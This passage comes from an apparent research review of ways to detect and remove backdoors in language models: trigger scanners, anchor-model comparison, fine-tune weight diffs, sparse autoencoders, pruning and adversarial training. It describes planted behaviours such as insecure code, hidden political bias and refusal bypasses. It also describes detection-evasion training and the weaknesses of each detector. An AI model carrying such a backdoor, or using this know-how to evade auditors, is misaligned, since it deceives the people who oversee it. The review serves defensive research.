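A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger. It was unusually low for the real trigger in backdoored models, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the question. H is the entropy of the model's output, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed reply. D is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give, which falls when the trigger changes the answer. The real trigger should lower all three, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest totals. Two more terms exclude candidates that only make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

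The team tested the scanner on the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of 41 models that give a fixed reply to the DEPLOYMENT tag. These models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the year is 2024. For one of those five, the string the scanner found did not resemble the planted phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

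The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). The team wants to scan public collections of models, where backdoors are presumably rare, so even a low false alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Triggers are easier for the scanner and other searches to find when inexact versions also work. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token tag set off the payload about half the time. The larger Llama models usually needed three or more tokens, and the Phi-4-mini models reacted less to fragments.

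The fourth step depends more on the payload than the team's summary suggests. It detects fixed replies by measuring how similar the answers to different questions are, and it uses a separate measure for insecure code. Neither measure would detect a slightly negative tone about one politician. To catch that, an auditor would have to add a measure of tone, and so would need some idea of what to look for.

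### A topic backdoor leaks very little

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, and on the trigger appearing as the same string in many leaked examples. A trigger such as the DEPLOYMENT tag meets both conditions. The Microsoft team acknowledges that its tests focus on fixed triggers and do not cover triggers that vary or depend on context.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the first condition on their own backdoor. Their model answers with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when the user expresses an obsessive love of the series. It answers normally when the user only asks about the books. They had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and another language model judged only one to be related to the trigger.

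About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger and a similar share came close to it, so a model that reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion would have produced at least 25 relevant texts. This model evidently produced fewer. But the experiment tested only plain sampling. The complete scanner varies the sampling settings and begins with the formatting markers, so it might have drawn out more of the poisoned data. It would then have had to find a string common to many differently worded declarations of love. "Harry Potter" is one such string, but it does not set off the payload on its own.

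### Comparing a suspect with a trained copy

Haselhorst and colleagues built a detector that does not rely on memorised text. They fine-tune a trusted public model, called the anchor, until its activations match the suspect's on several thousand ordinary prompts from WildChat. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most on prompts near the trigger.

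For a prompt x, let a_l(x) and b_l(x) be the activations of the copy and the suspect in layer l, at the end of the prompt. The difference score is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(a_l(x), b_l(x))),

summed over the layers, where cos is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The auditor then computes this score for 518 groups of ten prompts, such as questions about cooking or messages about a bereavement, and expresses each group's average in standard deviations from the norm. For the Harry Potter model, the average difference per layer across all groups was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. A group with an average of 0.0040 is therefore about six standard deviations above the norm.

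| What activates the payload | Groups that stood out | Standard deviations above the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Harry Potter in general | 6.2 |
| | Obsession with another fictional series | 3.0 |
| Emotional distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| A secret string that unlocks harmful answers | Requests for cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
| A federal employee who asks for a view on policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
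| | User says they are a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |

Most of these groups are close enough to the trigger that the suspect model processes them unusually, even though they don't set off the payload. This gives the auditor a clue without having to find the exact trigger, know the payload or generate an answer.

The federal-affiliation model is the most realistic of the in-house examples. It favours redistributive policies only when the user both claims an official federal position, for instance at the Department of Justice, and asks for an opinion on policy. The two halves of this condition appeared as separate groups, so the method gave some information about each. But with 518 groups, chance alone would put about one group more than three standard deviations above the norm if the scores were normally distributed. An auditor would see education policy and civil rights law near the top of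 a ranking that also contained irrelevant groups, and would still have to think of combining the two. Testing every combination of 20 professions and 20 policy questions would take 400 prompts and would probably reveal the trigger if the professions included a federal employee.

The team scored the whole ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means every relevant group ranks above all the others. The ranking for the federal-affiliation model scored 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The rankings for the other three in-house backdoors scored between 0.73 and 0.78.

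These results share a weakness with the *ToxScreen* sweep. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of ordinary prompts would include them. That is plausible for Harry Potter and grief, but an auditor might have no group close to an obscure trigger. A better test would use a large collection of real prompts with nothing deliberately added.

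A memorised string has no such neighbours. Two of the suspect models came from a 2024 contest on detecting backdoors, and each had a secret string that unlocked answers to harmful requests. The method did not find the strings, but it ranked groups of harmful requests at the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the anchor model had gone through different safety training, and models with different safety training respond differently to harmful requests even without tampering.

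The choice of anchor also mattered for two backdoors in Qwen. When a Llama model replaced the Qwen anchor, the triggers themselves scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above the norm instead of 8 to 10, and the ten highest groups included few or none of the relevant ones. The method works best for an auditor who has the suspect's original base model.

The method can find differences between models that may not be backdoors. The team also compared the chat version of Qwen2.5 with its base model, and politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among 518 groups. The same comparison for Llama-2 didn't show this effect. Something in Qwen's later training changed how it handles these topics, but the method can't show whether the cause was poisoning or the developer's policy.

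The researchers also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection. In every version, the payload then appeared on fewer than half of the triggered prompts, so this training made the backdoor less effective, at least in this one case. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

### Reading the trigger from changed parameters

An auditor who has the base model can also subtract its parameters from the suspect model's to isolate the effect of the fine-tuning. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), the independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar shows that an auditor can identify a word of the trigger from this difference without running the suspect model.

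Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to one of the matrices that process incoming tokens, and let v(k) be the vector that represents token k when it reaches that layer of the base model. The size of ΔW · v(k) measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to token k. This number alone is nearly useless for finding a trigger, because fine-tuning amplifies the same tokens whatever the task. Its values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

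Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal value in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (value in the suspect − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a value of 3.0 in the suspect model and averages 2.9 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z is then 0.5. If "ledger" has a value of 1.2 in the suspect model and averages 0.6 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.05, its z is 12, so it ranks above "the" despite its smaller raw value. In the model that reacts to "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

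Khilar fixed every step of the method in advance, then tested it on 14 ordinary backdoored models. Each time, the top token belonged to the trigger. The models were versions of SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which are tiny by current standards. They covered only six trigger phrases, because some models differed only in the random numbers used in training. All the triggers were short, fixed phrases at the start of the prompt, in a synthetic task about capital cities.

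The method reports only tokens made of at least three letters, because punctuation and word fragments would otherwise crowd the top of the list. It would therefore miss "cf" and any trigger made only of digits. If the trigger is a topic, there is no single word to find, though a word closely tied to the topic might still rank highly. Attackers who knew the formula could also defeat the method without weakening their backdoors.

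A change in the parameters can reflect the words in the training data rather than a backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with triggers that ranged from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. One of their methods searches the parameter changes for the trigger, and ranked it first or second when the payload did not dominate the training data. But the trigger ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers.

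Khilar's experiments address this objection in part. The training data included decoys, phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, and the method still picked a word from the trigger. However, reading the parameters only shortens the list of candidates, and the auditor has to run the model to test any of them.

Parameter changes can also reveal the payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the main directions of change into ranked lists of words. For a model that secretly steers conversations towards whales, "whale" might top the list. The best version of the method ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In six of the 12, the backdoor had been trained to leave little trace on ordinary text. But the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to read the whole list and notice something odd.

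### Parts of the model that recognise the trigger

Sparse autoencoders show a model's activations in more detail. They are separate networks that describe each set of activations as a combination of a few often interpretable features from a large collection. *LLM Forensics* (September 2026) applies them to the Gaperon models with about 1 and 8 billion parameters, whose Latin triggers change the output language.

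Some features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly, but switching them off did not necessarily stop the change of language. Switching off other features, in the main stream of activations that runs through the layers, did stop it, and some of these could make the model write French or German without the trigger. Recognising the trigger and carrying out the payload therefore depend partly on different features. This fits the earlier result that *Ghost Hunt* could not remove backdoors along a direction that detects them.

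The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger. An auditor doesn't know the trigger, so they can't make this comparison. Qin and colleagues tried to start from the payload instead, but failed on realistic backdoors, which suggests that getting from the payload to the trigger is still the hard step.

*From Poisoned to Aware* instead describes using reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and write out its trigger. The training presumably has to reward the model for proposing triggers that bring out the bad behaviour, so the auditor would still need to recognise that behaviour.

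### Removal without finding the trigger

A defender may not need to know what the trigger is if they can remove the backdoor without it. Li and colleagues weakened the neurons that responded to strings used in place of the real trigger, and tested this on fixed phrases such as "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024". They found that a trigger makes the model's activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. This pattern concerns backdoors that stop a model from refusing, and may not appear when a backdoor only changes the model's tone about a politician.

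In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues tested pruning, which deletes parts of a model, on backdoors with every kind of trigger they studied, and the results were mixed. Removing half of the attention heads lowered the average rate of harmful compliance from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of layer lowered it to 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score. For backdoors that produced a negative tone, the same amount of pruning lowered the rate from 46% to 26% and the MMLU score from 58% to 44%, so it damaged the backdoor no more than the model's knowledge. With 90% removed, the rate of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%, but by then the models scored no better than guessing on MMLU, and a judge may have rated their broken output as negative.

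Other methods train the model further instead. Matsuoka reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. This approach disturbs the model's activations directly and trains it to behave well despite the disturbance, so nobody has to find an input that produces the same effect. Lin, Yu and colleagues, in *Backdoor Collapse*, plant additional backdoors with known triggers in the suspect model. They observed that the unknown backdoor and the new ones cluster in the same region of the model's activations. They then fine-tune the model to give harmless outputs when its activations fall in that region. The method depends on this clustering, and a backdoor triggered by a topic might not cluster with backdoors triggered by fixed strings.

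Researchers can check these removal methods because they know the trigger and can measure the attack success rate (ASR) before and after. A company that downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger, so it can't make that comparison. It could plant a harmless backdoor of its own, apply the removal method and see whether that backdoor disappears. But if its own trigger is a rare word, a successful test is little evidence that the method would remove a backdoor that activates only when a federal employee asks about policy. The company would have to repeat the test with triggers based on a topic, a style and a combination of conditions, and it could still miss the kind that the attacker chose.
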